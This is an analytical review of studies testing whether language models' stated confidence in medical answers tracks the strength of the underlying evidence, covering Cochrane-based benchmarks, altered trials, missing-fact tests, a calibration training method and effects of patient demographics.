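Lacombe and colleagues ran a similar test on the classifications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Since 1971 its experts have sorted 1,053 chemicals, occupations and other exposures into groups by how strong the evidence is that each one causes cancer. Group 1 means carcinogenic to humans, 2A probably, 2B possibly, 3 not classifiable, and 4 probably not carcinogenic. The groups don't measure how much cancer an exposure causes.

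Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right IARC group 67% of the time when it answered without reasoning first. That score is hard to compare with its 42% on the climate statements. Newspapers and safety sheets often repeat IARC's classifications, so a model may have memorized them, and the paper doesn't give the score a model would get by always choosing the most common group.

IARC's scale has the same problem as the USPSTF's letters. Group 3 means that the evidence can't settle the question, while Group 4 means that it points towards safety. A scoring rule that treats the five groups as a single scale of decreasing confidence will confuse inconclusive evidence with evidence of safety.

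### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lets users limit how many tokens it uses for this. Lacombe and colleagues varied that limit from zero to the maximum of 24,576. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with up to 192 tokens, then dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum. Confidence also rose, from an average rating 6% above the experts' with no reasoning to 21% above at 384 tokens. On the cancer hazards, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and the excess confidence grew from 16% to 36%.

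The paper's abstract says that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. That claim is too strong, because the curve rises, falls and partly recovers, and the curve comes from only one model.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of trivia, maths and other questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had an expected calibration error of 0.04, against 0.13 for the ordinary version, although both got about 72% right. Calibration improved steadily as the models reasoned for longer, apparently because they considered alternatives and went back over their steps. *Beware of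 Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found something similar on tasks with several right answers, where longer reasoning made models more cautious as the tasks became harder. It describes short reasoning with high confidence as a sign of poor self-monitoring.

The two teams disagree partly because they varied different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that had learned to reason with models that hadn't, whereas Lacombe and colleagues varied how much one reasoning model could reason. Extra reasoning seems to do harm mainly when a model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, moving from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" as it reasons about a date, though the date was wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that deeper reasoning made models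 more confident on questions they got wrong at every setting. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Grading evidence from memory shares features with both kinds of task. Reasoning might help a model recall that the trials it knows about enrolled few people over 75. But it can't supply a trial the model never learned about, and a long argument for why a drug ought to work could easily lead the model to overrate limited evidence. None of these studies of reasoning length used graded medical evidence. In Tayebi Arasteh's test, only one of the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave usable grades without examples, and its accuracy was 12.5%.

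### Recalling what Cochrane concluded

Saying whether a treatment works, does not work, or has too little evidence to judge is an easier task than grading the evidence. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) turned 2,786 Cochrane reviews from 2018 to 2023 into questions of this kind. GPT-3.5 read each review's conclusion and labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and 74% of the labels were "not enough information".

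All six models scored below the 74% they would have got by giving the same answer to every question. Mixtral scored highest, at 62%. GPT-4 scored 41%, mostly because it answered "supported" 1,835 times, when that was the correct answer 543 times. One question asked whether programmes to improve how doctors prescribe several medicines at once lead to meaningful clinical improvement. According to the review, this is unclear, but GPT-4 answered that various studies had shown such improvements, including fewer adverse drug events.

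That looks like serious overconfidence, but two later question sets, also based on Cochrane abstracts, differ greatly from the earlier set in how often the evidence is too weak for a verdict. They are MedRevQA, from *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), and the set in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025).

| Question set | Years of the reviews | Model that wrote the labels | Share labelled as lacking evidence |
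|---|---|---|---|
| MedREQAL | 2018–2023 | GPT-3.5 | 74% |
| MedRevQA | 2000–2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 42% |
| Wang and Chen | 2010–2025 | GPT-4o | 12% |

The different years can't explain this, because MedREQAL has 2,057 reviews with too little evidence from six years, while Wang and Chen have only 1,054 from a period that includes those six years. The labelling models must have used different thresholds for too little evidence, which is easy to do when a typical conclusion says that a treatment "may" help. Each team checked 100 labels or question-and-answer pairs by hand and judged 86% to 92% of them fully correct, so these checks didn't reveal the difference. GPT-4's tendency to answer "supported" would have seemed much less of a problem against the third answer key, in which "yes" is correct 61% of the time.

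Wang and Chen tested GPT-5, which gave the right verdict on 68% of the questions, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini. It did much worse where evidence was lacking. Even under the most lenient of the three keys, it recognised only 37% of those cases, and when it answered "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the newest models in any of these studies, but both date from 2025 and stronger ones have since come out.

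In the same test, GPT-5 correctly identified the quality of the evidence 39% of the time. The options were high, moderate, low, very low and "missing", which meant that the abstract gave no rating. A model can hardly infer from a question whether the abstract left out its rating, so this figure probably understates how well GPT-5 can judge the quality of evidence.

Models may also repeat a verdict that was once correct. MedRevQA includes 512 questions for which the conclusion changed when the review was updated. GPT-4o gave the outdated verdict on 39% of them and Llama 3.3 70B on 32%. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers wanted better studies before saying whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, perhaps by a small amount. A model that still gave the 2011 verdict would be too cautious.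 On other questions, outdated knowledge can make a model too confident.

### Heart guidelines and well-known reviews

The most encouraging result comes from 2,581 recommendations by the American Heart Association. The association gives each one a level of evidence: A for several randomised trials or their pooled results, B for weaker trials or non-randomised studies, and C for limited data or expert opinion. Wang and Chen had models rate the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5 after reading only the recommendation. The average rating was 4.1 to 4.2 at level A, about 3.9 at level B, and 3.6 to 3.8 at level C.

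The ratings therefore fell as the evidence weakened, as they should. But they fell by only about half a point on a five-point scale between recommendations based on several randomised trials and those based on expert opinion. A reader who saw 4.2 for one recommendation and 3.7 for another would be unlikely to guess that the second rested on opinion.

The wording may have helped again. American heart guidelines phrase their recommendations according to strength, so a treatment that "is recommended" has stronger backing from the panel than one that "may be reasonable". Strong recommendations often rest on good trials, so a model could get the order right from the verb. Rewriting the recommendations in one neutral form would remove that clue. Tayebi Arasteh did this for the USPSTF claims, which name only the service and the group of people.

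A model may also do well on a topic because many people have written about it. GPT-5's verdicts on Cochrane reviews were right 59% of the time for the least cited reviews and 79% for those with more than 100 citations. Wang and Chen found that accuracy didn't rise with a review's age, so the difference doesn't seem to come from older reviews having had more time to collect citations. Researchers cite a famous review whether it found strong evidence or none. If confidence rises with citations as accuracy does, a model could sound most confident about the most discussed treatments, including those, like cannabis, with no high-certainty evidence.

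## Do models grow more cautious when the studies or facts they are given are weak?

To grade evidence from memory, a model has to recall what research exists and judge how good it is. When the studies are in the prompt, it only has to judge them. A model should be less confident when given one small trial with a wide confidence interval than when given three large trials that agree, and researchers can check whether it is. They can also withhold a test result from a case and see whether the model's confidence falls.

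### Reading the same studies as the reviewers

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies behind published Cochrane reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The prompt contains the full text of each relevant study if it is open access (114 of 329 articles) and the abstract otherwise.

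Models choose among five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". "Insufficient data" means no study examined that comparison and outcome, or the studies had too little data to analyse. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't draw a conclusion. Three annotators wrote the questions by hand. They kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers, so missing data should explain few of the disagreements.

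DeepSeek V3 did best of the 25 models, with 62% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60%. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026. DeepSeek V3 scored only 32% without the studies, so the studies clearly helped. Three clinicians who each answered 20 questions, taking about ten minutes per question, averaged 72%. With only 60 answers, the margin of error is at least 11 points either way, so the clinicians may not be better than these two models.

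The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Every model did poorly on "uncertain effect", which models often confused with "no difference".

One question asked whether infections were more common when people at school who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case took daily tests and kept attending than when they isolated for ten days. The reviewers had one trial and called the effect uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. None of the models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. It treated an inconclusive result as evidence that the two policies were equivalent, although the interval includes both a 25% fall in infections and a 22% rise.

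On other questions, the models overlooked flaws in how researchers ran the studies. For example, two trials compared early and delayed HIV treatment in people at risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One found no significant difference in the reaction and the other found significantly more of it with early treatment, so a model answered "higher". The reviewers were uncertain because there were few cases and because diagnosing the reaction is partly a matter of opinion, and the doctors doing so knew which treatment each patient had received.

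Models can also be too cautious. Three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". But the pooled result favoured continuous compressions (relative risk of survival 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46). Studies that are inconclusive individually can give a conclusive result when pooled, and a model will miss this if it counts how many found a significant difference instead of combining their numbers.

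### Accuracy that rises with certainty

Many of the reviews gave a GRADE level for the conclusion in question, and the models' accuracy rose with each step from very low to high certainty. MedEvidence measured accuracy and not confidence, so this rise doesn't show that the models' confidence followed the strength of the evidence. A model with 95% confidence in every answer would have scored the same as one that gave the same answers with 95% confidence when the evidence was strong and 55% when it was weak. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident, but they base this on which answers the models chose, not on the models' confidence in those answers.

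The rise in accuracy may also come largely from the mix of questions. Nearly all the questions whose correct answer is "uncertain effect" have poor evidence, and models rarely choose that answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of these questions and 65% of the others, regardless of study quality. If "uncertain effect" is the correct answer to none of the high-certainty questions and 60% of the very-low-certainty ones, the model will score 65% on the high-certainty questions and 32% on the very-low-certainty ones. Its accuracy would be about twice as high with the stronger evidence, even though study quality had no effect on how it answered.

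The answer key also omits the distinction that matters most for confidence, between high-certainty and low-certainty evidence. GRADE's wording marks low-certainty evidence with "may". *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 24 models, reports that annotators recorded both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower". A model is therefore not penalized for leaving out the "may".

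"No significant difference" became "no difference" in the same way, although a nonsignificant result can mean that the trials were too small. One question asked whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. Two trials found no significant difference. The third came close to significance (p = 0.08), and found a significant benefit among patients who had followed their assigned treatment. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which was wrong according to the answer key, based on a 2015 review. But trials published in 2017 found that closure does prevent some strokes, so DeepSeek V3's caution was reasonable.

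Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every source study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. They take this as a sign that models lack the skepticism of human experts.

The 92% is partly circular because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed with the review. They had it answer the question from that study alone and checked whether its answer matched the reviewers'. If a question has only one study, "full agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 had already answered it correctly. Two clinicians checked samples of these labels and agreed with the labels 74% of the time. Accuracy also rose with agreement in other models, for which the comparison is more informative.

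DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer on 41% of those questions when it read all the studies together. The result is more encouraging than it looks, because the model couldn't reach that answer from any single study.

### Asking for a grade before the answer

The models may have been able to judge the studies but needed explicit instructions to do so. To test this, the researchers wrote a second prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane review author. For each study, the model had to describe the design and participants and assign a level of evidence from a table. It then answered the question from its notes.

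Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The new prompt helped the five models that had done worst with the simple prompt, but it hurt several of the best. DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%.

This failure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the table in the prompt ranks evidence mostly by study design. A randomised trial with a narrow confidence interval goes near the top, a low-quality trial a little lower, and expert opinion at the bottom. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials, so most of their studies would rank high in the table. The reviewers' doubts came from missing data, few events and wide intervals, and a model could follow the table without weighing most of these. A prompt that went through GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty would be a fairer test. Even so, the models already do poorly at stating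 evidence grades from memory, and asking for a grade was not enough to make them read more carefully.

### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

A model reading a trial can also draw on its own knowledge, and if the two conflict, a careful reader would want to know why. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how models handle such conflicts by altering MedEvidence. They kept the 203 questions with a definite verdict and made up to four versions of each, replacing the treatment's name in both the question and the studies. The replacement was a made-up word such as "blirbex", a real treatment for a different illness, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. They left each trial's numbers and design unchanged.

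Nine models answered, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and several with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They could choose "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". For the altered treatments, the models chose "uncertain" more often without the studies than with them, so their answers partly reflected that something was wrong. With the studies in the prompt, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and their answers for poisons were similar to those for made-up words.

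Mo and colleagues also measured models' internal confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the four answers before writing anything. Without studies, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, spread its probabilities widely across the answers. With studies, it concentrated them on one answer and gave "uncertain" almost none, whether the treatment was a drug or a poison. The other models showed the same pattern.

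The models rarely objected in their written reasoning either. In one response, the model pointed out that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. More often, when a model noticed a problem, it explained it away, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. In up to 80% of the responses about poisons, the model showed no sign of having noticed a problem.

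Telling the models to be skeptical, and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible, had a small effect. "Uncertain" answers became more common, but no model gave them much more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones (the difference was always under 13 percentage points). Mo and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible evidence and passed its warnings to two small models. The small models mentioned the problem more often in their reasoning but still tended to follow the studies.

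In a case study of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish treatments from household objects using the model's activations. As the model read an altered trial in which a toaster was tested as a treatment, the classifier's label for "toaster" changed from object to treatment after about six mentions. The label did not change when the word appeared in random sentences from medical trials, so the account of the toaster as a treatment seems to have caused the change.

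Accepting some of the altered trials was sensible. New drugs often have names that sound made up, so there is no reason to doubt a trial of "blirbex". A user who pastes in a trial of bowling balls may also want to know what the text says, not whether it is true.

The altered trials were no weaker than the originals. They had as many participants and equally wide confidence intervals, and implausibility is not one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty. The study therefore tested whether models doubt absurd evidence, which leaves open whether they grow more cautious when evidence is weak.

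The study suggests a risk for patients whose treatment has been studied very little. If a doctor pastes in one small positive trial, the model's answer may not reflect what it learned in training about ten negative ones, just as its answers did not reflect what it had learned about toasters. The study did not test this case, and models probably learn the results of other trials less well than facts about toasters.

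### Telling a model that facts are missing

Evidence can also mean the facts of a patient's case. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o seldom chose "insufficient information" when they removed the correct option. They also tested warnings, adding one of three sentences to each of their 500 exam questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The table compares the results with no warning and with the strongest warning. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence.

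| Model | Average confidence, no warning | Average confidence, strongest warning | Confident errors, no warning | Confident errors, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 49.8% | 49.2% |

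The warnings hardly changed the models' confidence, and the paper concludes that the models failed to account for the uncertainty. But the warnings were false, because the researchers had not removed any facts from the questions. The models' accuracy also stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have dropped. GPT-5 was already well calibrated and correctly kept its confidence about the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already overconfident, and even a small drop in their confidence removed a good share of their confident errors.

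When the researchers took away the correct option, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence went up, from 98.7% to 99.8%. Its token probabilities for the chosen answers averaged only 66%. A user who saw only the stated figure would have had no sign that the question had become unanswerable. (The paper's figures for Llama-3 in this test contradict each other, with more confident errors than errors.)

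### Taking the facts away

A better test is to remove facts that matter and measure how much harder the question becomes. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) did this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, using 200 emergency admissions from the MIMIC hospital database, 209 cases based on US licensing exam questions (MedQA), and 280 questions that require combining facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue). They call the information the model has at a given moment its evidence state. For a medical case, one state might contain only the patient's history, another the history and an X-ray, and a third everything in the file.

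The model answered ten times for each state, and the researchers used the share of correct answers as its success rate. To measure its confidence before it answered, they asked it whether the information was sufficient, with A for answering now and S for seeking more, and took its probability of choosing A over S.

One case was a two-day-old boy who was vomiting bile and had not passed stool since birth. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 20% of its answers, and an X-ray raised this to 40%. The X-ray showed a blockage but could not distinguish Hirschsprung disease from other causes. When the model also had the biopsy result, which settled the diagnosis, it was right every time. But its confidence was already 96% with the history alone, and rose only to 99% with the X-ray and 100% with the biopsy.

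Untrained models erred in both directions. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions. The larger Qwen3.8-27B was underconfident on all three, as was Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese developer.

The models' confidence responded only moderately to the facts. Li and colleagues compared pairs of states for the same case and correlated the change in confidence with the change in success rate. Across four models, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.35 on the hospital cases and between 0.37 and 0.45 on the exam cases. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the correlation could be much lower; it was 0.10 for Qwen3.5-4B on the hospital cases.

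The Wikipedia questions show one reason why the correlations are low. On questions where each fact leads to the next, an untrained model became more confident with each relevant paragraph, whether or not that paragraph made the question answerable. With the first two of the three paragraphs, its confidence was 0.71 but its success rate was 0.06, because the answer was in the third.

### Two conditions, and why calibration is not enough

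Li and colleagues call a model's confidence "evidence-state calibrated" if it meets two conditions. The first is ordinary calibration, which requires that among all evidence states with the same confidence, the average true chance of answering correctly equals that confidence. The second is that between any two evidence states of the same case, confidence changes by as much as the true chance of answering correctly does.

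To show that the first condition doesn't imply the second, they split the error into two parts. Suppose a case has m evidence states, with averages c̄ and p̄. For two of those states, s and t, let δ be the amount by which the change in confidence differs from the change in success:

δₛₜ = (cₜ − cₛ) − (pₜ − pₛ)

The average squared error for the case is then

average of (c − p)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ δₛₜ²

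where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states. The first term is the error in the model's average confidence about the case. The second is the error in how its confidence responds to evidence.

The formula follows because the mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, and the variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of errors. The difference between the errors in two states is δ. The result for a whole test is the average over its cases, with each case weighted by its number of states.

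The table uses two of the states for the boy with Hirschsprung disease. The success rate is 20% with the history alone and 100% with the history, X-ray and biopsy, for an average of 60%. The model that gives 60% confidence in both states is hypothetical.

| Confidence | History only | With X-ray and biopsy | Error in the average | Error in the response to evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
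| Flat 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.289 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.045 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated on these two states, because it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time on average. But its confidence does not depend on the biopsy. Its remaining error, 0.160, is the variance of the success rate between the two states, and no other constant confidence would reduce it.

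Calibration doesn't even guarantee that the first term is zero when there is more than one case. For example, the model that was "75% sure" of everything was calibrated overall, but its confidence didn't match the average in either half of its questions.

### Training confidence to respond

The trained row comes from a method called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). A frozen copy of the model produces the ten answers for each evidence state, and their success rate, p̂, becomes the training target. A second copy then learns to match it by minimising

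−p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c)

Because p̂ is correct on average, the expected loss is lowest when c equals the true chance of success in every state. Li and colleagues also prove that the average squared error is at most half the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Since that error is the sum of the two terms, reducing the loss lowers the limit on both.

Training reduced the models' Brier scores by 20% to 60%. Platt scaling, a simpler correction, is also fitted to the success rates, but it only rescales the original confidence and can't change the order of the states. SuffiCE's Brier scores were 5% to 28% lower than those from Platt scaling.

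Confidence also followed the evidence better. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose to between 0.39 and 0.47 on the hospital cases and between 0.61 and 0.72 on the Wikipedia questions. On the exam cases it reached 0.47 to 0.63, but the improvement over Platt scaling for Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-4B was smaller than the variation between training runs. On the chained Wikipedia questions without the last paragraph, the untrained model had a confidence of 0.71 and the trained model had 0.16, much closer to the success rate of 0.06.

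Training on versions of the same case with different facts missing raised the correlation on the hospital cases. It was 0.39 with the full method, but 0.25 when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete cases only. Complete cases can teach a model which patients are hard to diagnose, but they can't teach it how a missing biopsy affects its chance of being right.

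The training carried over only partly to new material. After training on the hospital cases, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the exam cases better than the untrained model did, and its Brier score on them improved from 0.268 to 0.189, though training on exam cases lowered it further, to 0.107. Training on exam cases also improved the ranking of hospital cases, but the Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The model succeeded on about half the exam cases and about 80% of the hospital cases, so the confidence it learned from exam cases was too low for hospital cases. A confidence level learned on one population of patients may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model still ranks cases correctly by difficulty.

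### From a patient's file to the research literature

SuffiCE needs a known answer to each question. The boy's case came from an exam question with a set diagnosis, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. If nobody has tested a treatment in people like the patient, there may be no correct answer to mark against. A developer could use current guidelines as the answer key, but this might make the problem worse. A model that had memorised the old guidelines on compression stockings after a stroke would have had a success rate near 100% on that question, and SuffiCE would have trained it to be nearly certain.

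Missing research is also harder to notice than a missing test. Any reader who knows that a biopsy would settle the question can see that a medical file lacks one. But a question about statins for an 80-year-old with diabetes looks as complete as one about a 60-year-old, so a model will only become less sure if it already knows that trials left out patients like the 80-year-old.

In these tests, more facts usually helped the models. But in a question about treatment, an added detail such as the patient's diabetes can be a reason for more doubt. Li and colleagues' second condition allows for this, since it requires confidence to fall whenever the chance of success falls. However, their experiments covered diagnoses and Wikipedia questions and did not test whether the condition holds for questions about whether a treatment works.

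MedEvidence is closer to the problem of thin research, particularly for chatbots that search the literature before they answer. A chatbot that retrieves one trial with a wide confidence interval is in the same position as DeepSeek V3 with the school trial, except that its search may also have missed other studies. However, the benchmark's questions compare treatments rather than the effects of one treatment in different patient groups. A model could interpret a trial's confidence interval correctly but miss that everyone in the trial was under 70.

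The error decomposition would work for patient groups. A tester could replace the evidence states with versions of a question about different patients, and the second term would show whether confidence responds to the change of patient. Choosing p would be difficult. A success rate is a probability, so it determines how much confidence should fall. GRADE doesn't assign probabilities to "moderate" or "low", so a tester could check that confidence falls from one group to another but not whether it falls by the right amount.

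## Does confidence change with the patient group in the question?

A tester can find two opposite faults in a model's confidence by changing only the patient in a question. Suppose the question is whether a statin would help a 60-year-old with high blood pressure. Adding that the patient is Catholic doesn't change the strength of the evidence, so any change in the model's confidence is an unwarranted shift. The evidence is much weaker for a patient who is 80 and diabetic, so if the model's confidence doesn't fall, the fault is a missing shift.

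A model can avoid one fault and still have the other. For example, a model whose confidence never changed with the patient group would have no unwarranted shifts, but it would miss a shift wherever the evidence differed between groups.

### One extra sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026) test most directly for unwarranted shifts in confidence in their paper *Calibrated?*. They took 2,364 questions about adults from US medical licensing exams and inserted a sentence just before the final one, giving the patient's sexual orientation ("The patient identifies as homosexual"), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both.

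Nine models answered each version ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The researchers measured internal confidence with semantic entropy, which they divided by its maximum (ln 4 for four options) and subtracted from 1. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 100%, a nine-to-one split gives 77%, and an even split between two options gives 50%. The changes between versions are more informative than the levels, because these figures aren't probabilities of being right.

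The table covers five of the nine models. OpenBioLLM-70B is a version of Llama with extra medical training, and GPT-5.1 ran without its reasoning mode. Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to its original value.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | Brier score, "homosexual" |
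|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 | +6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6% |

The "homosexual" sentence lowered accuracy in all nine models, and the drop was significant in seven. The average drop was 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the "heterosexual" sentence, so a little under half of the drop seems to come from adding any sentence of this kind. Mentioning religion alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

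Testoni and Calixto also conclude that combining sexual orientation with religion does more harm than the two do separately. Their figures support this only for some models. In 8 of the 27 combinations that included "homosexual", accuracy fell by more than the sum of the two separate changes. Adding a religion made the drop smaller in OpenBioLLM-70B.

### Was this a failure of calibration?

Across all nine models, the "homosexual" sentence lowered confidence by an average of 2.2 points and accuracy by 2.7. In most of them, confidence fell about as much as accuracy, as it should in a calibrated model, so the paper's term "calibration crisis" is too strong for those models.

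The paper relies mainly on the Brier score, which gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, even if its calibration stays perfect. If a model's confidence always equaled its accuracy, a fall in accuracy from 84.3% to 81.4%, like Llama-3.1-70B's, would raise its Brier score by 14%. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose by 29%, so its confidence probably did become a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, though more mistakes could account for about half of the rise. Its expected calibration error rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points. GPT-5.1's stayed at 5.5, even though its Brier score was significantly worse with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual".

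GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest failure. It gave about three more wrong answers per 100 questions, but its confidence barely changed. If a hospital had referred every case below a certain confidence to a doctor, the extra errors would have led to hardly any extra referrals.

For the other models, calibration and evidence tracking give opposite results. OpenBioLLM-70B's drop in confidence was appropriate by the standard of calibration, because the model had become more likely to be wrong. But the evidence behind a diagnosis of osteoarthritis is just as strong in a gay patient as in anyone else, so a model that tracked the evidence would have kept both its answer and its confidence.

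The researchers also removed the answer options and had three of the models answer in their own words. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, judged the answers, and an intensive care doctor who checked 82 of them agreed with it on 89%. With the "homosexual" sentence added, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points and its confidence by 2.3. Even without an added sentence, GPT-5.1 got only 69% of the open questions right with a confidence of 90%, compared with 89% right and a confidence of 93% on the multiple-choice versions. Some of that gap may come from marking free answers against a multiple-choice key, which can penalise reasonable alternatives. Still, changing the format seems to have affected GPT-5.1's calibration far more than changing the patient did.

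### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

The test assumes that the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer. That is nearly always true when the sentence mentions religion, but sexual orientation can be a legitimate clue because some diseases are more common in some groups. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge this and don't try to separate stereotyping from a reasonable use of statistics.

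In one example, a patient had cirrhosis and failing kidneys. The correct diagnosis was hepatorenal syndrome, in which liver disease causes kidney failure, and GPT-5.1 gave that answer to the original question. When the researchers added that the patient was homosexual, the model changed its answer to kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing else in the case suggested, and its confidence stayed high.

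HIV is more common among gay men, so some adjustment could be justified. Suppose the facts of the case make hepatorenal syndrome 50 times as likely as HIV-related kidney disease, and the added sentence makes HIV ten times as likely as before. (Both numbers are invented, and the second is generous.) The odds would fall from 50:1 to 5:1, so confidence in hepatorenal syndrome should drop from 98% to 83%, and it should remain the answer. GPT-5.1 instead changed its answer with no change in confidence.

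A further check suggests that the models weren't mainly responding to real differences in disease rates. The researchers set aside 423 questions on psychiatry and substance use because earlier research had found higher rates of these conditions among sexual minorities. If the models were using these rates, the effects of "homosexual" and "heterosexual" should have differed most on these questions. In the four models tested, the two words had similar effects, although 423 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

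The position of the sentence also mattered. When the researchers mentioned orientation in the opening description of the patient instead of just before the question, OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy fell by 3.5 points rather than 7.2, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.5 rather than 3.1. Exam writers usually include details for a reason, so a sentence placed just before the question may look like a hint. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" made little difference.

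### Patients the question never described

Models can also introduce a patient group themselves. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) tested 47 models on 500 questions from each of four medical question sets. When a sentence was added telling the model to reason with attention to diversity, equity and inclusion, the share of responses that mentioned a race, income level or other trait absent from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. An irrelevant sentence of similar length left the rate at 0.7%. Different wordings of the equity sentence produced rates from 14% to 56%.

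Most of these additions were harmless. In 91% of cases, the model made a general statement about a population rather than attributing the trait to the patient. But an added trait changed the model's answer in 2.4% of responses, almost always to a wrong one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in a 40-year-old woman whose ethnicity the question didn't state. When the prompt included a sentence about disparities affecting minorities, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

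Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%, rather than the 2.4 points expected if 2.4% of responses had changed from right to wrong. Either the sentence also led models to correct some answers, or many of the changed answers would have been wrong anyway.

Mardian and Liu didn't measure confidence, but their result is relevant to cases where a model's confidence doesn't change with the patient group. Telling the model to consider who the patient is would be an obvious way to make it account for limited evidence. However, that instruction may lead the model to reason about a different patient from the one described.

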